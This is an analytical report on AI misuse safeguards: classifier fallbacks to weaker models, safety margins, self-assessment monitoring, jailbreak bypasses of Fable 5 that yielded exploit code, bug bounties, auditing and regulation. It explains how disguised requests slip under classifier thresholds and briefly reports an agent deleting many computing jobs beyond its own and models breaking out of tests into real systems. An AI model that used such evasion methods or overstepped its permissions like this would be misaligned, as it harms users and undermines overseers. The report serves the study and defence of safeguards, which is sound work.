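| Distillation | Opus 4.8 answers | Blocked | Blocked |

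Opus 5 needs no biology fallback because Anthropic considers it less capable than Fable at long research projects. It still has the narrower safeguards of Opus 4.8. Opus 5.5 is better at biology, so it has classifiers similar to Fable's. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* explains that flagged cybersecurity requests on Fable 5.2 go to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests go to Opus 5. Security teams and life scientists whose legitimate work the safeguards disrupt can apply for looser ones through two verification programmes.

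A visible notice also helps attackers, who learn at once that a classifier has flagged their request and can try other words. Anthropic makes this trial and error more expensive by charging for some requests that it refuses before generating any output. It charges for such refusals in biology, distillation and frontier model development because, it says, its false positive rates are lowest there. Cybersecurity is not on that list, which suggests that programmers are more likely than biologists to be flagged by mistake.

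### Why a fallback allows more false alarms

A false alarm costs the user the difference between the answer she would have had and what she gets instead:

loss per false alarm = value of the strong model's answer − value of the replacement

A standard refusal is almost useless to the programmer, so with a hard block she loses nearly all the value of the answer. Suppose, for illustration, that the reply from Opus is 80% as useful to her as Fable's would have been. With a fallback she then loses only 20%, and a provider could accept five times as many false alarms for the same total loss to its users. The real percentage must vary a great deal. An older model can probably answer the nurse's question about a painkiller just as well. The loss could be large for a program that takes days to write, especially since the conversation stays on the weaker model after the flag.

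The fallback model must also be unable to do the same damage as the model it replaces. Anthropic argues that Opus 4.8 lacks the hacking ability that makes Fable dangerous, and its test results give this some support. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that Mythos is far better than Opus 4.8 at developing exploits, while Fable, with its classifiers on, performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks. An attacker whom the classifiers catch therefore gets no more help than Opus 4.8 could already provide.

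The fallback causes problems for people who need to know which model they are using. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test prompts or sent them to Opus 4.8. On one programming test, ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%, so the score reflected Opus 4.8's performance rather than Fable 5's.

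### The safety margin

Anthropic sets the blocking threshold of its classifiers low enough to catch requests that are probably harmless but don't look clearly safe. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this zone the safety margin. Without it, the classifiers would miss harmful requests that look slightly safer than they are. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

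The next table uses invented scores, where a higher score means a request looks more dangerous. The classifier flags every request that scores at or above the threshold.

| Invented request | Score | No margin (0.45) | Ordinary margin (0.30) | Wide margin (0.20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain what a firewall does | 0.05 | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Fix a memory error in my program | 0.25 | Passes | Passes | Flagged |
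| Test my company's website for weaknesses | 0.50 | Flagged | Flagged | Flagged |
| Build a working attack, openly worded | 0.95 | Flagged | Flagged | Flagged |
| Build a working attack, lightly disguised | 0.35 | Passes | Flagged | Flagged |
| Build a working attack, well disguised | 0.15 | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The ordinary margin catches the lightly disguised attack. Among these six requests, the wide margin catches no additional attacks but blocks someone trying to fix a memory error. On real traffic, it would catch some attacks that score between 0.20 and 0.30, and the provider has to decide whether catching them justifies the extra false alarms.

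Anthropic argues that the margin also limits the damage from jailbreaks. Many jailbreaks get only one narrow kind of request past the classifiers, and that request often lies inside the margin, where it was probably harmless. A more serious jailbreak would have to get the requests that the margin surrounds past the classifiers, and a universal one would get a whole class of them past.

The margin works well if a disguise lowers the score only a little, but Karne's experiments with other classifiers suggest the drop can be large. No margin that users would tolerate could catch the last request in the table. The margin should help most against clumsy attackers and small weaknesses, and the output check has to catch the rest.

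### The launch and the export controls

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and reported that its safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Someone with twenty sessions a week might trigger them up to once a week. This rate is high compared with earlier classifiers. The system that Cunningham and colleagues tested in January flagged 0.05% of exchanges, although it covered only weapons, and a session can contain many exchanges.

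Most of the flags must have been false alarms. If one session in a thousand involved a real attempt at misuse and the classifiers caught every one, their precision at a 5% trigger rate would be:

precision = 0.001 ÷ 0.05 = 2%

The average also hides large differences between users. To release the model without waiting for a more precise classifier, Anthropic had sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. A biologist could therefore have seen a fallback in nearly every session, while a novelist might never have seen one.

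There was fairly good evidence that the safeguards stopped attackers. An outside bug bounty found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of testing. One of Anthropic's partners tried harmful cybersecurity requests in single messages, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable complied with none of them. The bug bounty was the more demanding test, because known techniques are the easiest to train a classifier against. The UK's AI Security Institute, which had only a brief period for testing, made progress towards a universal jailbreak but didn't complete one. Anthropic said at launch that preventing every universal jailbreak was probably impossible, and that it aimed to make them slow and expensive enough to detect in time.

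Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time and cited national security without giving details. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

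The cause was a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They used it to get the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic repeated the work with other models and found that less capable ones, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. It also found that every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code.

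Anthropic and the government seem to have been answering different questions. If an attacker could have got the same help from a cheaper model, the bypass did little harm, and Anthropic was right to call it minor. But the government could reasonably ask whether someone who had got past the classifiers once could go further with the same method. The public account of the bypass comes mainly from Anthropic, which had a strong interest in its being minor. The company also objected to recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people over one narrow jailbreak, arguing that the same standard applied across the industry would stop nearly every new release. That objection is hard to answer because no provider claims to prevent all jailbreaks, but it doesn't settle how serious a jailbreak would have to be to justify a recall. Anthropic has since begun work with other companies on a scale for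 judging severity.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic also says that researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

The 99% figure applies to one technique that Anthropic had studied for two weeks and trained a classifier to recognise, so a high result was unsurprising. It doesn't measure how well the classifier handles new techniques. The improvement also made the classifier more likely to flag ordinary coding and debugging, though Anthropic didn't publish by how much. Users who had no part in the dispute therefore lost the model for nineteen days and then faced more interruptions when it returned.

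### How Anthropic reduced the number of fallbacks

Biology was the first subject for which Anthropic substantially narrowed the classifiers. At launch, they caught nearly every biology question, including ones about blood tests and homework. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company rewrote the classifier's constitution, the list of permitted and forbidden subjects that also guides its earlier Constitutional Classifiers. The new version describes harmless uses in detail. Anthropic asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, generated new training data from the revised list and retrained the classifier. The retrained classifier, released in August, reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests.

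The drop in fallbacks came from a better description of what to allow. Changing the threshold alone could not safely have produced as large a drop, because it would have let through more harmful requests as well as harmless ones. Anthropic checked that the retrained classifier would still generally trigger on harmful and dual-use research, but that is not a measure of recall, and the 85% figure doesn't show whether the classifier now misses more than before.

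The nurse is one of the people who should have benefited. At launch, her question about a painkiller would probably have gone to Opus 4.8, with a notice. Since August, Fable is meant to answer everyday health questions and help healthcare professionals with clinical tasks. But toxicology is still on the list of dual-use subjects, and the dose at which a drug becomes poisonous is a toxicology question. The classifier has to identify her question as clinical. If it doesn't, she should still get a useful answer from Opus 5, which is much better than the standard message or evasive rewrite that other systems might have given her.

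Drug developers and virologists gained little, because Fable still sends most of their work to Opus 5. Anthropic says this is because medical research and weapons research can involve the same steps. To make a live vaccine, for example, scientists have to grow the organism that causes the disease. Even a better classifier can't tell identical requests apart, so Anthropic relies on checking who these users are.

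A classifier can also protect only the traffic that passes through it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes conversations with contractors that the biology classifiers never checked. More accurate classifiers would not have helped in that case.

In September, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with a wider safety margin for cybersecurity, because the model was better at hacking. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch, although a wider margin should have produced more. One reason may be that Anthropic had also changed its policy to allow some requests that were correctly flagged under the old rules. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code for any user, a task that Anthropic's June post had given as an example of an ambiguous request that the classifiers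 block.

Fable 5.2 followed in November. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic's early testing showed about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. These three figures allow a rough estimate of what had been triggering the classifiers. If c is the share of Fable 5.1's blocks that concerned cybersecurity, and nearly all the others concerned biology, then:

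0.60 × c + 0.40 × (1 − c) = 0.55, so c = 0.75

About three-quarters of the blocks would have been for cybersecurity, but the published percentages are rounded, so the true share could easily be anywhere from 60% to 90%. Even at 60%, programmers and security staff had most of the interruptions.

The biology figures can also be combined. If the August update left 15% of the original fallbacks and Fable 5.2 removed 40% of those, then:

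0.15 × 0.60 = 0.09

Fable 5.2 would therefore have about 9% as many biology fallbacks as Fable 5 had at launch. The two tests covered different models and probably different users, so this figure indicates only the rough scale of the change. Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones. If so, the earlier classifiers caught a great many requests unnecessarily.

### Controls that do not block

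Some of Anthropic's controls let the user keep the same model and receive a complete reply. In response steering, for example, Anthropic adds instructions to the system prompt after a classifier detects a likely problem. The user may still get help with the harmless part of the task. Steering is less reliable than blocking a reply because it works only if Claude follows the instructions, and a user who has already bypassed Claude's training may be able to bypass these too.

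Standing instructions in a system prompt can have a similar effect. In testing before the June launch, Anthropic found that Mythos 5, and therefore Fable 5, had become worse in some ways at responding to users who talked about suicide and self-harm. Changes to the system prompt on Claude's website and apps largely corrected this. In September, the safety instructions in that prompt also improved Mythos 5.1's handling of harmful requests, in single messages and in longer conversations. A company that builds a companion app on one of these models writes its own system prompt, so its users don't automatically get this protection.

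A second control adds a banner alongside the reply. Anthropic runs a small classifier on Claude.ai that looks for signs of suicidal thoughts and for fiction about suicide or self-harm. When it finds either, the banner shows the user where to get support. A false alarm does little harm, since a novelist who sees the banner still gets her scene. Because the banner is separate from the reply, a rewriter couldn't remove its crisis resources, whereas the rewriter that Hu and colleagues tested sometimes removed such resources from replies.

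The third control is self-assessment, which users don't see. After Claude finishes a reply, an instruction prompts it to review the whole conversation, including that reply. Business Today reports that Claude then writes a short assessment, which can include the type of harm, the reason for the flag, its priority and whether Claude refused. Anthropic uses these assessments for monitoring and later review, and they can't stop a reply. The system has been running since June and covers a large part of Claude's traffic, on every model from Fable 5 onwards.

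Self-assessment takes little extra computation because Claude has already processed the conversation to answer it. The Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo's *অনৈতিক আচরণ শনাক্ত হলে গোপনে কথোপকথন পর্যালোচনা করবে ক্লড* reports that each check uses about ten extra tokens and that total computation rises by less than 2%. Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers raised it by about 24%.

On Fable 5, self-assessment caught 78% of the potentially harmful conversations that a more expensive classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. It wrongly flagged 1% of harmless conversations. The 78% measures agreement with the other classifier, which also makes mistakes. Harmful conversations that both miss are not counted, so the true recall could be lower than 78% if there are many of them. It could be higher if the expensive classifier raises many false alarms that Claude rightly ignores.

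Even a false positive rate of 1% produces a lot of work. Suppose that 1,000 of 1,000,000 conversations are harmful, and take 78% as the recall:

precision = 780 ÷ (780 + 9,990) ≈ 7%

Thirteen out of fourteen flags would be wrong. That error rate would be intolerable in a control that blocked replies, but here the mistakes create extra work for Anthropic's reviewers, who can start with the high-priority cases. A flag may also cause Anthropic to keep a user's conversation for investigation, and the user gets no sign that this has happened.

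Two results suggest that self-assessment finds things other controls would miss. When researchers removed some kinds of fraud and cyberattack from the training examples, Claude still detected 90% of such cases. Guards with fixed categories did far worse on subjects they had not been trained for. In August alone, self-assessment identified more than 100,000 incidents related to child sexual abuse linked to a single customer, which Anthropic reported to the authorities. Claude also assesses requests it refused, so this number doesn't show how often it complied.

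Self-assessment is probably weakest against skilled attackers, as Anthropic acknowledges, because the model judging the conversation is the one the attacker has been trying to mislead, and it still has everything he wrote in front of it. If he has convinced Claude that a harmful task is legitimate, Claude may well assess it as legitimate too. Because these failures are correlated, a separate classifier, even a less intelligent one, may be more useful against such attackers. An assessment that looks for harmful activity would also probably pass over the lonely user's conversation, even if it described many evenings of loneliness, because she is not misusing anything.

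Conversations can be reviewed afterwards only if someone stores them. Anthropic stores all traffic on Fable and Mythos models for 30 days by default, logs each time an employee views it, and promises not to train models on it. For business customers who can't accept this, Anthropic is testing automated monitoring of data that stays in the customer's own systems.

### OpenAI's and Google's systems

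OpenAI began using reasoning models as monitors before Anthropic introduced Fable's fallback. Its April 2025 system card for the models o3 and o4-mini described a monitor that reasoned about whether a conversation involved dangerous biology. OpenAI tested it on 309 conversations that red teamers had flagged as unsafe, and it caught all but four of them, or 98.7%. With so few misses, the true rate for such conversations could plausibly lie between about 97% and 99.6%. The monitor's recall in practice was probably lower, because the test used recorded conversations, whereas a determined attacker who was blocked would try again with different words.

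The Safety Reasoner cascade and the layered safeguards planned for the Astra models have made OpenAI's approach quite similar to Anthropic's, which combines a probe, a second model and later review.

The Google error rates in the table below come from Kramár and colleagues, whose findings shaped the probes in Google's public Gemini services. These rates predate Gemini 4, Google's current model, and may not describe its filters. The OpenAI figure is even older.

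| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check | A probe that looks for suspicious exchanges (Opus 5) | Small classifiers that look for a subject | A probe that looks for cyberattacks |
| Second check | A model trained to judge input and output | A model that reasons from a written policy | A prompted Gemini model, for uncertain cases |
| Published result | Triggers in under 5% of sessions (Fable 5 at launch) | 98.7% recall on 309 flagged conversations (2025) | 0.7% of short ordinary prompts and 6.7% of harmless security questions wrongly flagged |

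The bottom row can't be used to rank the companies because each reports a different measure. Anthropic's figure is the share of all sessions that were flagged, correctly or not. OpenAI's is recall on difficult cases, and Google's are false positive rates. A system could do very well on any one of these and badly on the other two. A fair comparison would require running all three systems on the same harmful and harmless conversations.

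A notice matters more in Anthropic's design, which can fall back to a weaker model after the second check, than in a system that blocks the reply. A user whose reply is blocked can see that something has gone wrong, even if the message explains nothing, as with the names that ChatGPT could not write. A fallback without a notice would be much harder to spot, because the user would get a fluent answer and might conclude that the better model had made a mistake.

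### Why Anthropic paused new releases

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. The pause applies to models after Fable 5.2, which had come out three weeks earlier with safeguards that Anthropic described as no weaker than earlier ones.

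It is possible for filters to be good enough for one model and not for its successor, even if they work equally well on both. The expected damage from misuse is roughly:

expected damage = number of attempts × share that succeed × damage per success

If a new model makes each successful attack five times as damaging, the filters have to let through only a fifth as many to keep the risk the same. More capable models will probably also attract more attempts. Anthropic could reduce the share that succeed by widening the safety margin again, as it did for Fable 5, but this would bring back many of the false alarms that it spent the summer and autumn removing. Falling back to the safe model would also become less attractive as the gap between the two models widened, because users would lose more with each false alarm.

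## What outsiders can inspect and test

Anthropic has made its next releases depend on better misuse filters, and it will largely judge for itself whether the filters have improved enough. To check that judgment, outsiders must be able to read the rule that a control applies, reconstruct individual decisions, and measure how often the control is wrong. A company can allow one of these without the others, for example by publishing its whole policy but keeping no record of decisions.

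| | Reading the rule | Reconstructing a decision | Measuring error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static filter | Easy, if the company publishes the list | Exact | Easy, with test messages |
| Trained classifier | The policy may be readable, but the weights are not | The verdict usually repeats, but gives no reason | Easy for open models, hard for private ones |
| Supervisory agent | The prompt is readable | The verdict may change, and the stated reason may be wrong | Hard, because tests need whole conversations |

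### Reading the rule

ChatGPT's list of blocked names was short enough to read in a minute, but users had to discover the names by accident. A supervisory agent's rules are mostly in its prompt, which a company can publish, as SHIELD's developers did, or keep secret. A classifier's policy doesn't include the threshold that determines how borderline cases are classified.

After Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic published an unusually detailed list of what the model's cybersecurity classifiers should stop:

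| Group | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, hiding from antivirus software | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Block until Anthropic can better verify who is asking |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many, though the safety margin blocks a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, log analysis, installing patches | Allow |

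The programmer who wants to test her company's website can learn from this list that the classifier was designed to flag requests like hers, and someone whose debugging triggered a flag can learn that it was probably a mistake. Neither can find out how close the request was to the threshold.

To audit a language model that applies a written policy, an outsider needs the exact text that the model receives and the exact version of the model. Even a faithful summary of the policy may not be enough. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) tested safety judges with policies that differed in wording but not in meaning, and some verdicts changed. Depending on the model, between 18% and 43% of the changes were in clear cases where the rewording should have made no difference. In one such case, moving an irrelevant exception to the front of the policy changed a unanimous "unsafe" verdict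 to "safe".

### Running the same case twice

The simplest way to reconstruct a decision is to submit the same text again. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (2026) did this with several moderation systems. General-purpose language models acting as judges changed between 4.0% and 8.6% of their verdicts. Llama Guard 3, a trained classifier, changed none on the task reported for it.

Developers can reduce the variation by fixing the model's version and setting its "temperature" to zero, which removes deliberate randomness from its choice of words. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) describes a test of Gemini 2.5 Pro under these conditions. The model compared two answers to each of 50 prompts, ten times over. It was unanimous on 40 prompts. On the other ten, any two runs disagreed about 32.2% of the time, which gives an overall rate of:

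0.20 × 32.2% ≈ 6.4%

In a similar comparison between two closely matched models, *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) found that 21.2% of outcomes changed on an identical rerun. Neither experiment concerned safety, but both suggest that the verdicts that change are mainly the close ones. The nurse's question about a painkiller is a close one, so a supervisory agent might pass it on Monday and flag it on Tuesday under the same policy.

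Voting can make a model's verdicts more consistent, depending on the rule. If a model flags a borderline exchange 80% of the time, a majority of five votes will flag it 94% of the time. A rule that requires all five votes, like the one Rath and colleagues preferred for their chaperone, will flag it only 33% of the time, so two identical conversations could easily end differently.

Having a second system judge the first doesn't settle what the first should have done. *Style Over Substance* (2026) compared eight automated safety judges, one of which only matched keywords, on chatbots' replies to jailbreaks. All eight agreed on just 55.5% of the replies.

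A company that wants to account for a decision later has to record it when it is made. The record should include the text that the control evaluated, the versions of the model and policy, the score, the threshold and the action taken. For a supervisory agent, that text may be weeks of private conversation, so a complete record is also a serious risk to the user's privacy.

### Reasons that are wrong, and reasons that don't help

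Most guards return a label without a reason (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026, *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*). Some newer ones write out their reasoning, but their developers have generally not tested whether it is faithful, meaning that it reflects what produced the verdict.

There are good reasons to doubt models' explanations of their own outputs. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that language models have no access to the internal processes behind their outputs, that asking for an explanation can change the answer, and that models may invent a rationale that is coherent or pleases the reader. The paper on *RealGuard* (2026), a guard that its developers present as auditable, warns that the guard's explanations may mislead.

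The best evidence that models' explanations do carry some information about their criteria comes from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which covers 18 models. For example, a model might judge which of two patients is more likely to have heart disease and explain why. A second model then predicts how the first would answer if a detail such as a patient's age were different. The second model predicted better when it could read the explanation. Explanations that other models wrote for the same answers helped less, even when those models were stronger. But an average improvement doesn't show that the explanation of a particular refusal is accurate.

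An auditor can check some explanations directly. ARBITER, a guard built by Islam and colleagues, lists the words in a prompt that led it to an "unsafe" verdict. If removing those words doesn't change the verdict, the explanation was wrong or incomplete. Islam and colleagues report that ARBITER's verdicts depend on the words it cites.

Even a true reason can be useless to the person who receives it. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) gives the example of a family applying for public housing in the United States. The family has too much money and also owns a suitable home, and either fact disqualifies it. A language model correctly explains that the family's assets exceed $100,000. If the family reduces its assets and applies again, the home will still disqualify it.

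Arunkumar V collected 141,750 explanations of denied requests from 20 models. Among standard explanations of denials with more than one reason, 17,859 fully named at least one true reason. In 37% of these, the person would still have been refused after changing everything the explanation mentioned. The strongest models did much better, giving workable explanations for 92% to 99% of denials with more than one reason. Most of the weaker models also improved when asked for every applicable rule.

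The nurse could have the same experience if her message triggered one rule about self-harm and another about poisons. A notice that mentioned only self-harm would lead her to write a second message that also fails. Generating the notice from the control's record of which rules fired would be safer than letting a chatbot guess. A complete list of those rules would help attackers even more than a bare notice does, so providers have a reason to disclose less about weapons rules than about self-harm rules.

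### Eleven months without a log

Anthropic collects feedback on Claude from people who work for outside vendors. Between May 2025 and April 2026, its classifiers against biological weapons did not run on any of their conversations. The Next Web, quoting Anthropic's risk report of August 2026, attributes this to a setting meant only for internal use, which switched off both blocking and logging. Reviewers received no warnings because the system had logged nothing to flag. About 50,000 people produced around 133 million exchanges during this period. The vendors had vetted them, many without adequate screening.

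The transcripts themselves had survived, so Anthropic could have Claude Sonnet 5 search everything the contractors had written. The search narrowed down as follows:

| Transcripts | Number |
|---|---|
| Flagged as high risk | 1,197 |
| From Anthropic's own teams | 757 |
| From deliberate red teaming at vendors | 378 |
| Left to explain | 62 |

Staff read all 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations could have been used for good or harm. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

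That is fairly reassuring about the transcripts Sonnet 5 flagged, but reviewers can't tell from them what it missed. A random sample of the others would help only a little. If reviewers read 3,000 unflagged exchanges and found nothing harmful, they could be 95% confident that the rate of harmful ones was below about 1 in 1,000. At that rate, 133 million exchanges could still include up to about 133,000 harmful ones.

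A control's log must keep working when the control is off. A separate program could count how many exchanges the chatbot answers and how many the classifier checks. The contractors had about 400,000 exchanges a day, so the gap between the two counts would have been obvious within a day. The company could also send a known forbidden request through every route each morning and raise an alarm if no flag appears. The lack of flags would have been another sign, because the classifiers should have produced about 200 a day at the 0.05% rate that Cunningham and colleagues measured on ordinary traffic.

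Anthropic concluded that other such unknown gaps were now more likely. Its previous risk report, from February, did not cover the feedback platforms, and the company has since raised its self-assigned risk rating from "very low" to "low".

The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) recounts a smaller case from the same report, with a similar lesson. An AI agent working for an employee, outside the company's monitoring, deleted a large number of computing jobs. Anthropic believes that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this because it has no record.

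### Measuring errors from outside

Anyone can download an open guard and test it, as Karne did. With a private one, an outsider can send harmless requests through the public chatbot and count the refusals. The "benign" entries in Anthropic's list would be a good starting point. Recall is harder to measure because the tester has to send harmful requests and may lose their account for doing so. They also can't always tell whether a refusal came from a classifier or from the model itself.

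Only the provider can see how a control performs on real traffic. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* quotes Anthropic as saying that providers will see threats in real-world use that even governments can't.

Counting the harmful exchanges that a control misses takes a lot of work, even for the provider. In the invented example near the start, the control with the 1% false positive rate let through 100 harmful exchanges among about 989,000 harmless ones. Someone who read a random sample of 10,000 of these exchanges would find about one of the 100. This may partly explain why the recall figures from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google come from test sets or from comparisons with another classifier.

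The figures companies publish are often counts of what they caught. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic made 15,079 reports of suspected child abuse to the American clearing house for such reports. Hash matching accounted for 12,614 of them, and a classifier that looks for new material accounted for 2,018. Without an estimate of what both methods missed, nobody can tell whether a higher count next year would mean better detection or more abuse.

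### Who has been let in

The British and American government institutes have both tested Fable's safeguards. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the August report, the UK's AI Security Institute finds new jailbreaks much more effectively than Anthropic's other methods.

Members of the public have also tested classifiers. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) gives results from an open challenge on chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four completed all eight, and each took an estimated 33 hours or more. As in the earlier red teaming, the classifiers tested were not the ones Anthropic deployed, and Anthropic cautioned that the deployed ones might be less robust.

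Automated attacks can do better than people. In October 2026, Anthropic compared its own automated attack system with human submissions to its biological weapons bug bounties, using eight questions and three generations of classifiers. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks or months. Outsiders can't repeat the comparison because Anthropic hasn't yet published the system's details.

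A staff member of METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring of its own internal use of Claude and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. The weaknesses that Anthropic already knew about appear only in the unredacted risk report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* contains no complaints about how Anthropic presented its evidence, but the section it reviews concerns AI that does research, not filters on a chatbot's replies. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes a pilot with METR and groups at Stanford and Oxford on how people use Claude.

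No outsider has audited the August report as a whole. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can demand an external review but has not done so. Anthropic did ask a copy of Claude Mythos 5, which had access to internal messages and documents, whether the draft was misleading. After 24 minutes, Claude wrote that the section it had reviewed was largely faithful, but objected that Anthropic had completely redacted one of the most informative incidents. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this assessment, but it was not an independent audit because Claude is the company's own model.

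Giving testers access also carries risks. Some outside organisations receive unreleased models with weaker cybersecurity safeguards, and models have broken out of such tests into real systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says the company now asks these organisations to commit to a set of safe practices. Anthropic has also promised to embed independent evaluators, with deeper access than external testers usually get, and plans to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support them.

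Some secrecy is justified, since attackers could reuse a published list of attacks that worked. But that is a poor reason to withhold how often attacks succeed. A government institute could examine the failures in private and publish only how many there were.

### Rating a jailbreak

A count of jailbreaks treats a trivial one and a disastrous one as equal. Together with its list of forbidden uses, Anthropic published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, or CJS, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Four criteria determine the score:

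- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools that already exist.
- Breadth: how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
- Ease of weaponisation: how little effort and skill it takes to turn the method into a working attack.
- Discoverability: how easily an attacker could find or obtain the method.

The assessor adds the four scores and converts the total to a level. If the capability gain is zero, the level is CJS-0 whatever the other scores are. The assessor may raise the final level, for example if no fix is likely soon, but may not lower it.

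Suppose a researcher finds that formatting a request in an unusual way makes a chatbot search for software flaws when it should not. The table shows this hypothetical jailbreak in three situations.

| | It finds only flaws that free tools also find | It finds flaws that only top experts could; the method is secret | The same method appears on a public forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | None | High | High |
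| Breadth | High | High | High |
| Ease of weaponisation | Low | Low | Low |
| Discoverability | Low | Low | High |
| Result | CJS-0 | A middling score | A higher score |

Publishing the jailbreak makes it more severe even though the chatbot has not changed, while progress in other tools can make it less severe. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a chatbot find the flaw that month, before any other tool could, would have been serious. A jailbreak that lets a chatbot find it today is CJS-0, because every scanner detects it.

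It makes sense to measure what a jailbreak adds, but doing so makes the score depend on other companies' behaviour. If several providers release capable models with weak safeguards, a jailbreak of any one of them adds nothing and scores zero. The rule would also have favoured Anthropic in its dispute with the US government in June, when the company argued that cheaper models could do what the jailbroken Fable had done.

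Another weakness of adding the scores is that a narrow, laborious and secret jailbreak gets a low total even if it reveals a catastrophic flaw. Only the assessor's discretion can correct that, and at present the assessor is likely to be the company whose model failed. The scale would be more useful to governments if someone else assigned the scores, but they would need access to the model and to the competing models that set the baseline.

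### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, including how they tested the model and the results. They must give this documentation to the EU's AI Office on request, but they don't have to make it public. Providers of the most capable models must also carry out adversarial testing and report serious incidents.

The Act requires automatic logs for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, which do not normally include general chatbots. It also requires that people be told they are talking to an AI, but has no specific rule that they be told when a filter has blocked or rewritten a reply.

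Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires disclosures that are more useful to an auditor. Companies that host users' content must give reasons when they remove it, and most must publish indicators of their automated moderation's accuracy, including its possible error rate. But the law covers only some features of Claude's website. Anthropic lists its prompt classifiers among protections that also apply to parts of the service outside the law's scope, so the company doesn't appear to have to publish an error rate for ordinary chats.

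European data-protection law gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of some automated decisions, but only those with a legal or similarly significant effect. A chatbot's refusal to answer one question about a painkiller would rarely have such an effect, but the loss of an account that someone needs for work might.

Two California laws passed in 2025 add some duties. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report critical incidents to the state and disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments. SB 243, on companion chatbots, requires operators to publish how they respond to users who express suicidal thoughts. From July 2027, they must also report how often they referred users to crisis services. That count would not include the lonely user's conversation, because she has not mentioned suicide.

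Anthropic (2026) has proposed that governments require developers of the most advanced models to use external evaluators and to disclose results, risks and incidents continually. The proposal concerns catastrophic risks, so it would do more to expose a failing bioweapons classifier than a companion app that fails to detect a user's isolation.

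## Objections to an agent between user and chatbot

The EU's AI Act has no specific rule that a company must tell users when a filter has rewritten a reply, so the objection to hidden changes is mainly a moral one:

1. Users take a chatbot's answer for the best it can give unless something indicates otherwise.
2. A mediation layer can make an answer worse without leaving a sign.
3. It is wrong to let people rely on an answer that someone has secretly made worse.
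4. Therefore, a mediation layer should never make an answer worse without telling the user.

If a rewriter removes the poisonous dose from the nurse's answer without telling her, she may conclude that there is no clear figure. The same problem arises with crisis resources, which Hu and colleagues' rewriter sometimes removed. A user who doesn't know that the original answer included a telephone number won't know to ask for it.

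### Fable 5's hidden limits

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it deliberately weakened some of the model's answers without notifying users. It disclosed this on page 13 of a 319-page system card, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Willison (2026) quotes the original wording, which Anthropic has since replaced. The limits applied to requests about developing frontier language models, such as how to build the software that trains them or design the chips they run on. Fable answered these requests itself instead of falling back to Opus, and Anthropic listed three ways of making its answers less effective:

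- Prompt modification changes the text that the model receives.
- Steering vectors are sets of numbers that the system adds to the model's internal state, much as Karne did with a guard.
- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of weights and leaves the rest of the model alone.

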